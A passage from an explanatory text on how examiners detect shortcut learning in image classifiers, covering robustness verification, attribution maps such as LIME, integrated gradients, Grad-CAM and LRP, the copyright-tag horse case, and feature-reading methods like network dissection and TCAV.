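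A search for reversed correlations will tend to find some, so the controls matter. Salaudeen and colleagues checked their selections on classifiers they hadn't used to make them. Random selections of images kept the positive correlation, and selections of the most frequently misclassified images had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal. In a collection that mixes photographs with paintings, cartoons and sketches, they found the reversal in only about 6 percent of the external images. A reversed correlation strongly suggests a shortcut but doesn't identify the spurious feature, so someone still has to look at the images and work out what they have in common.

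Testing a classifier on altered images gives a more specific answer, as editing the Kenwood frames one detail at a time would. D'Amour and colleagues call this a contrastive evaluation because it compares matched versions of one image instead of averages over many. However, each comparison tests only the feature that the tester chose to alter. The edit can also leave traces that the classifier may react to, such as a hard edge around a wolf pasted onto grass.

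### Proving that a label cannot change

All these tests try out a sample of images. Formal verification proves a statement about every image in a defined set, including images that nobody ever generates. The usual statement is local robustness, which Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, define in essentially this way:

for every image x′ such that |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i, argmax f(x′) = argmax f(x)

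Here x is an actual photograph and xᵢ is one of its pixel values. The function f returns the classifier's scores, and argmax picks the label with the highest score. The number ε is the largest change allowed in any pixel value, for example 2/255 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). The formula means that no combination of pixel changes of at most ε can alter the label.

Testing every combination is impossible in practice. One of the farmer's photographs consists of 49,152 numbers. If each can stay the same or move one step up or down, there are 3^49,152 possible images, a number with more than 23,000 digits.

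Verification tools calculate with ranges of values instead of single values. Suppose a unit computes 2a − b and replaces negative results with zero. If a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, the activation must lie between 0.5 and 1.1 for every image in the set. The tool calculates ranges like this layer by layer. If the original label's score stays above all the others throughout the final range, the tool has proved that every image in the set keeps that label.

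The calculated ranges are often wider than the true ones, because a simple calculation ignores that two units may depend on the same pixel and vary together. When that happens, the tool splits the problem into cases, for instance one where a unit is zero and one where it is positive, and tries to prove each one separately. The number of cases can double with every split, so large networks take a lot of computation to verify.

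Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning tool in this annual competition, α,β-CROWN, completed all 18 proofs it attempted for VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. Each proof covers one photograph and one set of permitted changes, ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 input numbers. Although the network is large, the 18 proofs cover only images close to a few photographs.

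Vision transformers are much harder to verify. The two in the competition had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and an accuracy of about 60 percent on CIFAR-10. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 test cases, and α,β-CROWN came next with 123. Most cases with known counterexamples had already been filtered out of this benchmark, so a false proof might go unnoticed. α,β-CROWN's figure is more reliable because it gave only one incorrect result elsewhere in the competition, while ACT gave ten.

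Verification tools can also find failures. The competition included three traffic-sign classifiers, two of which were more than 95 percent accurate on German signs. No tool proved any of the 45 robustness statements about these classifiers, and α,β-CROWN disproved 36 of them, producing for each an altered image that received a different label.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but these networks tend to be less accurate. One that Kaulen trained this way for the competition labelled 83.5 percent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and the tool could also prove robustness at an ε of 2/255 for 66.0 percent of all test images. For a similar network trained for an ε of 8/255, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 percent. Jordan's ordinary networks averaged 94.4 percent accuracy on the same dataset.

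The random seed also affects how often robustness can be proved. Le and Cao trained ten small networks on handwritten digits until each reached about 99.4 percent accuracy, then tried to prove local robustness for 100 test images per network. At one value of ε they succeeded for 54 percent of the images on average, but the standard deviation between networks was 29 percentage points. The tool had five minutes per image, so some proofs may have failed for lack of time. Still, the result fits the pattern of networks with nearly identical accuracy behaving very differently in other respects.

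A proof of local robustness doesn't show that a classifier uses the right feature. Suppose a classifier averages the brightness of a strip along the edge of each photograph, where the clinic lays its white ruler. The average is about 0.9 with a ruler and 0.5 without, and the classifier labels the photograph "malignant" if it is above 0.7. If no pixel changes by more than 8/255, or about 0.03, the average can't change by more than that, so the label stays the same.

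That is a complete proof of local robustness for every photograph in the archive. The classifier that relies on rulers is correct and provably robust on 96 percent of them, compared with 35.5 percent for the network that Kaulen trained for the same ε. It still misses every cancer in a clinic without rulers. A classifier that relied on faint textures in the mole might well be harder to verify, because small changes to many pixels can produce a faint texture but not a ruler.

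In principle, a specification could require the label to stay the same when the ruler disappears. But whoever writes it has to think of rulers first, and nobody has a formula for the set of all realistic photographs of a mole without a ruler. The competition includes some more meaningful changes, but they are modest. In one benchmark, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. In another, a second network slants handwritten digits, and the proof covers everything it can produce within a certain range. Such a proof applies to real slanted digits only to the extent that the second network reproduces them accurately.

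### Is rigorous testing enough?

Some researchers argue that good enough testing makes explanation unnecessary, and their best analogy is medicine. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that how lithium affects mood is still uncertain. Trials had shown that patients got better. Doctors have also made serious mistakes by relying on plausible mechanisms. In 1989 a large US trial found that two drugs increased deaths among patients who had had a heart attack, even though the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats and so should have saved lives.

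Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021) that existing explanation methods for image classifiers and other medical AI can't reassure a doctor about an individual decision. They considered thorough validation, including external validation, a more direct way to establish that a system is safe and effective. A convincing but wrong explanation could do harm by making people less careful.

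The argument is stronger if the test takes place where the classifier will be used, because a random sample of a clinic's own patients reflects whatever is unusual about that clinic. If the clinic without rulers tested the classifier on 500 of its own photographs, about ten of them malignant, the classifier would miss all ten. The test would expose the failure even if nobody had thought of rulers or looked inside the network.

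A random sample contains unusual conditions only as often as they occur. Suppose a clinic uses rulers just as the archive's staff did, except for a visiting nurse who photographs 1 percent of the patients and never uses one. If 2 percent of moles are malignant, a sample of 500 photographs would contain on average 0.1 cancers photographed by this nurse without a ruler. Showing that the classifier misses at most 10 percent of such cancers would take about 30 of them, and therefore about 150,000 photographs. A failure this rare does little harm until the clinic decides to save time and everyone stops using rulers. To catch the problem beforehand, a tester must suspect that rulers matter and deliberately collect photographs without them.

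The comparison with drugs is also imperfect. An aspirin tablet has the same active ingredient in every clinic, whereas a classifier's input changes with the camera, the software and the habits of the staff. Retraining can also change the classifier itself, so that it behaves differently on images from new sources even if its test score stays the same. And knowing how aspirin works did prove useful. In the 1970s pharmacologists discovered that it blocks the production of substances that contribute to pain but also protect the stomach, which helped to explain why some patients bled.

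Inspection can suggest which condition to test. If it shows that a classifier relies on a ruler in the image to detect cancer, testers must still measure how many cancers the classifier misses in images without one. How often inspection suggests a condition to test in practice is an empirical question, but audits have found shortcuts in some classifiers that scored well.

Casper, Li and colleagues (*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, 2023) point out that a test set can miss failures that depend on features outside the data, and that methods which analyse a classifier on a given dataset, such as attribution maps, have the same limitation. The ruler is in the archive, so an attribution map could draw attention to it even if nobody had thought of rulers. But if next year's camera prints an orange date in the corner, and no available photograph has one, neither an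 accuracy test nor an attribution map on those photographs can show how the classifier will respond to it. They therefore concentrate on methods that construct images from scratch to provoke a particular output.

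## Methods that trace a decision to parts of the image

Software usually displays an attribution map as a heat map over the photograph. Two methods can produce different maps of the same photograph without either being wrong, because they define a pixel's contribution to the output differently.

### Hiding parts of the photograph

The simplest method is to cover part of the photograph and measure how the score changes. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2014), Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the score for the correct label at each position. On one of the farmer's photographs, a square 16 pixels wide that moves 8 pixels at a time has 225 positions, so mapping the scores takes 225 runs of the classifier. If the "wolf" score drops only when the square covers snow, the classifier is probably relying on the snow rather than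 the animal.

Covering one part of an image at a time misses features that can substitute for each other. Suppose a classifier gives "wolf" a score of 0.9 if a photograph contains either a wolf's build or snow, and 0.1 if it contains neither. In a photograph of a wolf in snow, covering either the wolf or the snow leaves the score at 0.9. The map of score changes is therefore blank, even though the classifier will label every husky in snow a wolf.

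LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced together with their wolf and husky experiment, hides parts in random combinations. The software divides the photograph into patches of similar colour and makes many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out. The classifier scores every copy. LIME then fits a simple formula to those scores:

g(z) = b + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + … + cₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if patch i is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The software chooses b and the c values to minimize the squared differences between g and the classifier's scores, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The c values form the map. Researchers call such a formula a local surrogate because it approximates the classifier only for variations of one photograph.

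With just two patches and equal weights, the classifier that accepts either a wolf or snow gives this result:

| Wolf | Snow | Classifier's score | LIME's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Visible | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Visible | Hidden | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Hidden | Visible | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Hidden | Hidden | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The best fit is b = 0.3 with 0.4 for each patch, so LIME does reveal the snow. But the formula is off by 0.2 in every row, because a sum of separate contributions can't represent the fact that either patch alone is enough.

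As with any edited image, the score may also drop because the grey patches look strange, and not because the hidden part mattered.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

The gradient gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the score would change if that value rose slightly and the others stayed the same. Training algorithms calculate gradients by working backwards through the network, and a single backward pass can give this rate for each of the 49,152 inputs in the farmer's photograph.

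Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, demonstrated a weakness of the gradient with a network that has one input:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

In a model with a single input x, the output might rise from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stay at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, because a small change in x doesn't change the output. A gradient map would therefore assign x no importance, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0. Image classifiers can have similar plateaus. Once the score for "wolf" is near its maximum, slightly clearer fur may not raise it.

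Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline image x′, usually a black one, and gradually fades it into the photograph x. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the result by the total change in the pixel:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the photograph). In the example, with a baseline of 0 and x = 2, the input at each point on the path is 2α. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the integral is 1/2. Multiplying this by the total change in the input, 2, gives an attribution of 1.

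The exact attributions for all pixels add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the photograph's score and the baseline's. This property, called completeness, provides a check on the computed attributions, because computers approximate the integral by adding up gradients at separate points. In the example, 20 evenly spaced points give a total of 0.9 and 300 give 0.993, if the slope at the corner counts as 0. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5 percent of the correct value.

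The choice of baseline can hide a shortcut. Any pixel that has the same value in the photograph and the baseline gets an attribution of zero, because the first factor in the formula is zero. The map therefore can't show the black markings on a ruler if the baseline is black, or pure white snow if the baseline is white.

Sundararajan and colleagues defended integrated gradients by arguing that, within a certain class of methods, only theirs had all the properties a good method should have. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and proves uniqueness from different sets of properties. But someone still has to choose the properties. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, the first rising from 0 to 1 and the second from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients gives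 all the credit to the first input because it is smaller along the whole path. Shapley values, the basis of the popular method SHAP, average over every order in which the inputs could change, and give each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

### Working backwards through the layers

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017, builds its map from a late layer of the network. In ResNet-50, the last convolutional layer turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 2,048 channels, each a grid of 7 by 7 activations. Grad-CAM calculates the gradient of the chosen label's score with respect to every activation and averages it over each channel's grid, which gives one weight per channel:

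map = max(0, w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + w₂₀₄₈A₂₀₄₈)

Each A is a channel's grid, and each w is that channel's weight. The maximum removes negative values, so only evidence in favour of the label remains. Grad-CAM then stretches the 49 cells to the size of the photograph. Each cell corresponds to a patch 32 pixels wide, so Grad-CAM can mark the corner where a ruler lies but can't separate the ruler from the skin right beside it.

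Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score itself and divides it among the units of the previous layer, then divides their shares among the layer before, until it reaches the pixels. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, give the basic rule:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Rⱼ is the share that unit j has received, and zᵢⱼ is what unit i contributed to unit j's activation. If a unit holds a share of 0.8 and two units contributed 3 and 1 to it, they receive 0.6 and 0.2. The shares at the pixels again add up to the score.

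Because LRP follows the network's wiring, it can give different answers for two networks that always produce the same output. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed such a pair, with inputs a and b:

- max(0, max(0, a) − 1 − max(0, b))
- max(0, max(0, a − 1) − max(0, b))

For a = 3 and b = 1, both networks output 1. If the constant −1 receives no share, the basic rule assigns 1.5 to a and −0.5 to b in the first network, but 2 and −1 in the second. Integrated gradients, with a baseline of zero, assigns 1.5 to a and −0.5 to b in both networks.

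An examiner's choice of method often depends on how much access the developer provides:

| Method | What the examiner needs | Work for one map |
|---|---|---|
| Covering parts | Scores only | Often hundreds of runs |
| LIME | Scores only | Often hundreds or thousands of runs |
| Gradient | Gradients at the pixels | One backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients at the pixels | Usually 20 to 300 backward passes |
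| Grad-CAM | Activations and gradients at a late layer | One backward pass |
| LRP | Weights and activations of every layer | One modified backward pass |

A clinic that sends its photographs to a company's server and gets back only scores can use just the first two.

### A horse classifier that read copyright tags

A test set may contain thousands of photographs, each with its own map. To reach a conclusion about the classifier, somebody has to find what the maps have in common.

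Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. One was a neural network. The other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises local patterns of edges with a fixed formula and passes the summary to a simple classifier. They were almost equally good at finding horses, with average precisions of 81.6 percent for the network and 80.5 for the older classifier. (A classifier gets 100 percent on this measure if it ranks every photograph of a horse above all the others.)

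LRP maps for the neural network marked the horse and rider. For some photographs, the maps for the older classifier marked the lower left corner, which contained a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had one. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the benchmark's creators had collected the photographs automatically from Flickr, and that neither they nor the participants noticed the tags for years.

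Edited photographs confirmed what the maps suggested. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from a horse photograph, the older classifier no longer recognised a horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, it detected a horse. Removing the tag from the horse photograph barely changed the neural network's output. The older classifier also recognised boats mainly by the water, and it labelled a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane.

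After finding the tag by looking through maps one by one, the researchers developed spectral relevance analysis to automate most of this work. The software shrinks each map to 20 by 20 cells, links it to the maps that resemble it most, and looks for groups with many links inside them and few between them. It estimates the number of groups from the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links. If there are four completely separate groups, exactly four eigenvalues are zero. Groups of real maps overlap a little, so the software counts the eigenvalues near zero that come before a jump.

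The analysis sorted the older classifier's horse maps into four groups. In one, the maps marked a horse and rider, and in another, the hurdles at show-jumping events. In the other two, they marked the tag, with one group for upright photographs and one for wide ones. The same analysis found no such division in the photographs themselves, so the groups reflected how the classifier used the photographs and not just how they looked.

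The researchers already knew about the tag, so this result shows only that the method can recover a known shortcut. Their other finding is stronger evidence because it revealed a shortcut they had missed when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye. The neural network accepted only square images, so the software had filled the space around each photograph by repeating its border pixels, which usually produced plain blue strips in photographs of aeroplanes. Spectral relevance analysis revealed that the network used these strips to recognise aeroplanes. Changing how the software filled the space strongly affected the network's output.

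A newer type of classifier also relied on the tag. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) describes a deep network trained to separate the horse photographs from ordinary ImageNet pictures. The network's maps marked the tags as well as bars, grids and fences.

### Comparing maps statistically

Spectral relevance analysis still needs a person to look at the groups and recognise what is wrong, so it fails when people can't see the shortcut. For example, networks can determine a patient's sex from a brain scan, but clinicians generally can't identify the features that would let them do so reliably.

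*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou et al., 2025) presents a method called OSCAR. If an examiner suspects that a classifier for fluid around the lungs relies on the patient's sex, they train two more classifiers. One predicts sex from the X-ray, and the other is a reference classifier that detects fluid but is trained on data in which sex and diagnosis are unrelated. The software then makes attribution maps for all three classifiers, divides every map into the same regions, and ranks the regions by importance. The median rank of each region across all the test images gives one ranking per classifier.

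If the suspect classifier relies on sex, its ranking should resemble the sex classifier's. But the two could also agree simply because both use the middle of the picture, so OSCAR removes whatever agreement the reference classifier can explain. The result is a partial correlation:

r = (r_TS − r_TB × r_SB) / √((1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_SB²))

T is the classifier under test, S is the classifier that predicts sex, and B is the balanced reference. If T and S have a correlation of 0.8 and each has a correlation of 0.5 with B, the partial correlation between T and S, controlling for B, is 0.55/0.75, or about 0.73.

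To test OSCAR, the researchers trained classifiers on skewed data. The 10,000 training faces included only 25 blond men and 25 women with other hair colours, so a classifier for blond hair could do well by recognising gender. Across faces, chest X-rays and brain scans, the partial correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97. As they added more images that broke the pattern, the correlations fell towards zero for X-rays and below zero for faces.

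They also used OSCAR's results to weaken the network's activations in regions linked to gender or sex and strengthen those linked to the intended task. The table shows the percent accuracy for the worst of the four combinations of label and sex. The last column is a control, in which they applied the same adjustments in the wrong places.

| Images and network | Before | After | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
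| Faces, ResNet-50 | 20.8 | 74.8 | 21.1 |
| Faces, Inception-v3 | 17.2 | 38.0 | 27.1 |
| X-rays, ResNet-50 | 25.9 | 30.3 | 21.2 |
| X-rays, Inception-v3 | 34.6 | 33.4 | 26.1 |

For faces, then, OSCAR located something the network used. For X-rays the benefit was small or absent, perhaps because the fluid isn't always in the same place. OSCAR also requires images that line up with each other, as cropped faces do. The main limitation is that the examiner has to suspect a particular feature and have labels for it.

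Averaging over a dataset can also hide a shortcut that appears in different places in different images. In a follow-up, *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) made the comparison separately for each image and sorted the results into eight recurring patterns. They used half of the test images to learn which patterns tended to accompany errors, then ranked the other half by risk. On five datasets with deliberately skewed training data, the 20 percent of images ranked riskiest contained between 31.5 and 73.8 percent of the errors, or about 1.6 to 3.7 times as many as a random sample of the same size would contain on average.

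The selection was not very stable, since two independently trained sets of classifiers shared only about 26 to 53 percent of their riskiest images. A developer who has labels for the suspected feature could also find many of these errors by scoring the classifier on each subgroup separately. The maps add information about where in the image the problem may be.

Achara and colleagues checked this information by covering an eighth of each image. Covering the regions linked to the intended task lowered average accuracy on every dataset, by up to 26.5 percentage points. Covering the regions linked to the shortcut narrowed the gap between the best and worst subgroups by 11.8 points in one X-ray test, but widened it by 9.7 points in one test on tissue samples. They don't consider these tests conclusive, because covering part of an image also makes it unlike the training images.

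### Scrambling the network

A map is useless for inspection if it would look the same for a network that had learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the maps at each stage. In another test, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels.

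When the researchers scrambled the network's upper layers, gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, but maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back, barely changed. Guided backpropagation maps are sharp and attractive, but they mostly trace the edges in the photograph, which an edge detector could do without a network. Sixt and colleagues reported in *When Explanations Lie* (2020) that several versions of LRP were also largely insensitive to the later layers. This doesn't undermine the horse finding, because removing and adding the tag changed the classifier's output regardless of what any map showed.

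Several researchers objected to the tests. In 2018, Sundararajan and Taly replied to an early version of the work, which had found that integrated gradients, like other methods, produced similar maps for trained and random networks. They showed that the maps seemed similar because the comparison ignored whether attributions were positive or negative, and counted pixels whose attribution was zero only because they matched the baseline. After they corrected both problems, the maps were uncorrelated.

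In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Yona and Greenfeld argued that the choice of task had influenced the results. If the object is the only thing in the picture, even very different networks may have to use the same pixels, so their maps will look alike even when the maps are accurate.

Binder and colleagues, some of whom had helped develop LRP, raised two further problems in 2023. Scrambling only the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. Units with large activations in those lower layers are still likely to affect the output strongly, so the maps shouldn't change completely. Binder and colleagues also showed that uninformative noise can score very well on the test, because noise changes every time it is generated.

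A method that produces nearly the same map for a trained network and for one whose weights have been thoroughly scrambled is a poor choice for finding shortcuts. But if the two maps differ, that is only weak evidence that the trained network's map is right. To check a map, researchers need to know what it should mark, so they also test these methods on classifiers with planted faults.

### When the same attribution fits opposite behaviour

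Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, and the example with one input illustrates why it exists. With only one input, completeness forces the attribution at x = 2 to equal f(2) − f(0). Suppose three functions are all 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2. The first is the earlier example, which is flat at x = 2. The second is x/2, which is rising there. The third climbs to 3 at x = 1 and is falling at x = 2. All three get an attribution of 1, so the attribution doesn't indicate whether a small increase in x would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

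The theorem extends this to functions with many inputs, under three conditions:

- The attribution method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP qualify.
- The type of classifier is flexible enough to combine any given behaviour near the photograph with simple straight-line behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size are.
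- The baseline includes values outside the range of changes that the examiner is asking about. A black image normally does.

Suppose an examiner wants a rule for deciding, from the attributions alone, whether a classifier is sensitive to small changes in a feature. The rule's sensitivity is the probability that it flags a classifier that is, and its specificity is the probability that it clears one that isn't, each taken for the classifier on which the rule does worst. The theorem states:

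sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Flipping a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no such rule can guarantee a better result than guessing.

The guarantee has to hold for every possible classifier, including contrived ones, and the methods might do better on trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. On images, integrated gradients, SHAP, LIME, the plain gradient and a smoothed version of it all performed close to random guessing. But these tests measured the effect of changing one pixel by up to about 10 percent of its range, while an examiner wants to know about a ruler that covers hundreds of pixels. The theorem applies to groups of pixels too, but these experiments provide little evidence about how often maps mislead people about objects of that size.

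The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, which always gives the right answer for sufficiently small changes. In the example with one input, the gradient of 0 at x = 2 correctly describes the effect of a small change to the input, while the integrated gradient of 1 correctly gives the difference between the output and the baseline's output. Neither shows what would happen if somebody took the ruler out of the photograph.

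Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining a specific question and then answering it by running the classifier many times on altered inputs, such as photographs with the ruler erased. A map can still save work by helping to identify what to erase, as it did with the copyright tag.

### Where, but not what

Even a perfectly accurate map shows only which pixels mattered, not whether the classifier used their colour, texture or shape. If a map marks a husky's flank, the classifier may be responding to the outline of the body, the pattern of the fur or its grey colour. The farmer may want it to use only the outline.

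The copyright tag was easy to interpret because it occupied a corner that contained nothing else relevant. The tint in Delzer and Bender's tissue images covers every pixel, including the cancer cells. A map that marks the cells would look reassuring to a pathologist whether the classifier relied on their shape or their tint. Achara and colleagues had this problem in their 2026 study, where the spurious feature in the tissue and skin images was the hospital or collection they came from. A source can leave traces in staining, colour, resolution and texture throughout an image. Weakening the network's activations in particular regions didn't reliably reduce the gap between subgroups.

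Maps also don't show how parts of the image interact. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that integrated gradients doesn't address interactions between inputs or the logic the network applies to them. A map that highlights the wolf and the snow equally could come from a classifier that needs both or from one that accepts either, and only the second would report a wolf in a snowy field with no animal in it.

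An examiner can separate some of these possibilities by changing one property at a time. Converting the photograph to grey removes the colour but keeps the outline, while cutting it into small tiles and shuffling them destroys the outline but keeps much of the texture. The examiner can also look inside the network for units that respond to fur, snow or a particular tint anywhere in the picture.

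## Methods that read the features a classifier has learned

To find out what a unit responds to, an examiner can run thousands of photographs through the classifier and look at the few that activate it most. In a convolutional network, the unit is usually a whole channel. A channel computes an activation at every position in the picture, so software can also highlight where the activation is strongest. If a unit's top 15 photographs show wolves, sledges and ski lifts, but the highlight always falls on white ground, the unit probably responds to snow.

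### Giving units names

Looking through the pictures takes a long time when a layer has hundreds of units, and two examiners may describe the same pictures differently. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the naming. They put together a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, the software finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 percent of all positions in the collection. It then compares the region above that level with the region labelled for each concept:

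overlap = area in both regions / area in at least one of them

If a unit marks 6,000 pixels, the labels mark 9,000 pixels as snow, and 3,000 pixels are in both regions, the overlap is 3,000/12,000, or 0.25. The unit gets the name of the concept with the highest overlap, if that overlap is above 0.04. This threshold is so low that if the unit and the snow each cover 5,000 pixels, 400 shared pixels are enough, and 92 percent of what the unit marks could be something else. But a much higher threshold would exclude concepts that cover large areas. If snow covers 10 percent of the collection, a unit that marks 0.5 percent of it can't get an overlap above 0.05, even if it marks only snow.

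Bau and colleagues checked the names with human raters, who saw 15 highlighted pictures per unit and judged whether a phrase described most of them. For interpretable units in the last convolutional layer, the raters accepted 71 percent of the automatic names and 91 percent of the names people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 percent. The method can only assign names from its labels, so if nobody has marked rulers in the image collection, a unit that detects rulers will get no name or a wrong one.

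"Network Dissection" tested whether single units match concepts better than random mixtures of units do. The experiment took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and replaced them with random mixtures by rotating the space of activations. The number of different concepts that matched a unit fell by 80 percent, so the original units do correspond more closely to concepts people can name. But the rotation didn't affect what the network could do, since the next layer can undo it. A classifier can therefore use snow without having a snow unit, and an examiner who finds no such unit can't conclude that the classifier ignores snow.

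Networks also develop units that respond to things nobody labelled. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined a VGG-16 network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, such as airfields and kitchens. One of its units responded to aeroplanes. The researchers set a threshold on this unit's activation and used it to detect aeroplanes in ImageNet photographs. It was 85.6 percent accurate, giving equal weight to photographs with and without aeroplanes.

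### A baseball that turns a whale into a shark

Example photographs of what a unit responds to also contain unrelated details. Feature visualisation avoids this by synthesising an image. The software starts with random noise, calculates how each pixel must change to raise the unit's activation, changes all the pixels slightly, and repeats this many times. The network's weights stay fixed. Without further constraints the result often looks like static, so researchers add rules that favour smoother images. The software can do the same for a combination of activations across a whole layer.

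For *Activation Atlas* (2019), researchers ran a million ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1, a convolutional classifier, and recorded one layer's activations at a random position in each photograph. They arranged these lists of numbers on a flat map, with similar ones close together, then divided the map into small cells and averaged the activations in each. For each cell, they synthesised an image that would produce the average activations and estimated which labels those activations supported.

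They then compared the activations that supported "grey whale" with those that supported "great white shark". Among the shark activations, they found one whose synthesised image looked like both the red stitching on a baseball and white teeth in a pink mouth. It supported the label "baseball" most strongly. If the network was using the same feature for both, a baseball might count as evidence of a shark. The researchers pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the top label changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it changed to "baseball".

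Other comparisons led to similar predictions. The network seemed to detect a diver's air tank with features it also used for steam locomotives, so the researchers added a locomotive-like object to a photograph of a snorkel to push the prediction towards "scuba diver". Adding noodles to a photograph of a frying pan was less effective at changing the label to "wok". In a larger test, the researchers tried each of ten patches on 1,000 photographs of the relevant class. The patches produced the intended label in about two out of five photographs, or about half when the researchers chose the best corner and size. They also tried patches of random noise for comparison, because any patch may hide part of the whale.

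This is good evidence that inspection can find faults that accuracy testing misses, because the researchers predicted the error from the network's features and then produced it. A subgroup test would have been little help, because test sets don't include photographs of whales with baseballs. The error came from two visually similar things sharing a feature. The baseball isn't a typical spurious feature, because baseballs presumably don't appear with sharks in the training data. But the researchers picked their examples from a single network and say that not every comparison leads to a working patch. The test also doesn't show how often such errors would occur in ordinary photographs.

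### Testing a concept with TCAV

An examiner who already suspects that a classifier uses a particular concept can test for it directly. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a method for this called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). To find out whether a classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras, the examiner collects a set of striped images and a set of random ones. The examiner then runs both sets through the network up to a chosen layer and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations. The concept direction is perpendicular to the boundary between the two sets of activations and points towards the striped set.

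For each photograph of a zebra, the software then calculates whether the "zebra" score would rise if the activations moved slightly in that direction:

S = g · v = g₁v₁ + g₂v₂ + … + gₘvₘ

Here v is the concept direction and g is the gradient of the score with respect to the layer's m activations. Suppose a layer has two units, the direction is (0.8, 0.6), and the gradient for one photograph is (0.5, −0.2). Then S is 0.40 − 0.12 = 0.28, which is positive, so more stripes would raise the score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's photographs for which S is positive. If S is positive for 83 out of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.83.

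Any set of images produces a direction, even if the set has no meaning. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random images for comparison. They keep the concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer, "dotted" seemed important for zebras but failed this test.

In two widely used ImageNet networks, TCAV confirmed some sensible connections, such as the one between red and fire engines. It also found that a concept direction for women was highly relevant to "apron", and that a direction for arms mattered more for "dumbbell" than the other concepts tested. Each dumbbell concept used only 30 pictures, which an examiner could collect in a few minutes. Researchers also tested TCAV on networks trained on photographs with captions written into them, and the scores closely tracked whether a network relied on the caption or the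 picture.

The TCAV paper includes a medical example, a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 1, TCAV gave a high score to a type of aneurysm that is more typical of grade 2, and the network did often mislabel grade 1 as grade 2. A confusion matrix would have shown the same error, but TCAV also suggested a cause. A doctor consulted for the paper said she would like to tell the network to give these aneurysms less weight.

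The TCAV score counts only whether S is positive, so a concept that raises every zebra's score by a negligible amount gets a perfect 1.0. Kim and colleagues note that a different measure could include the size of the effect. The direction may also represent something other than the intended concept. If most of the striped examples are shirts, for instance, it may partly represent clothing.

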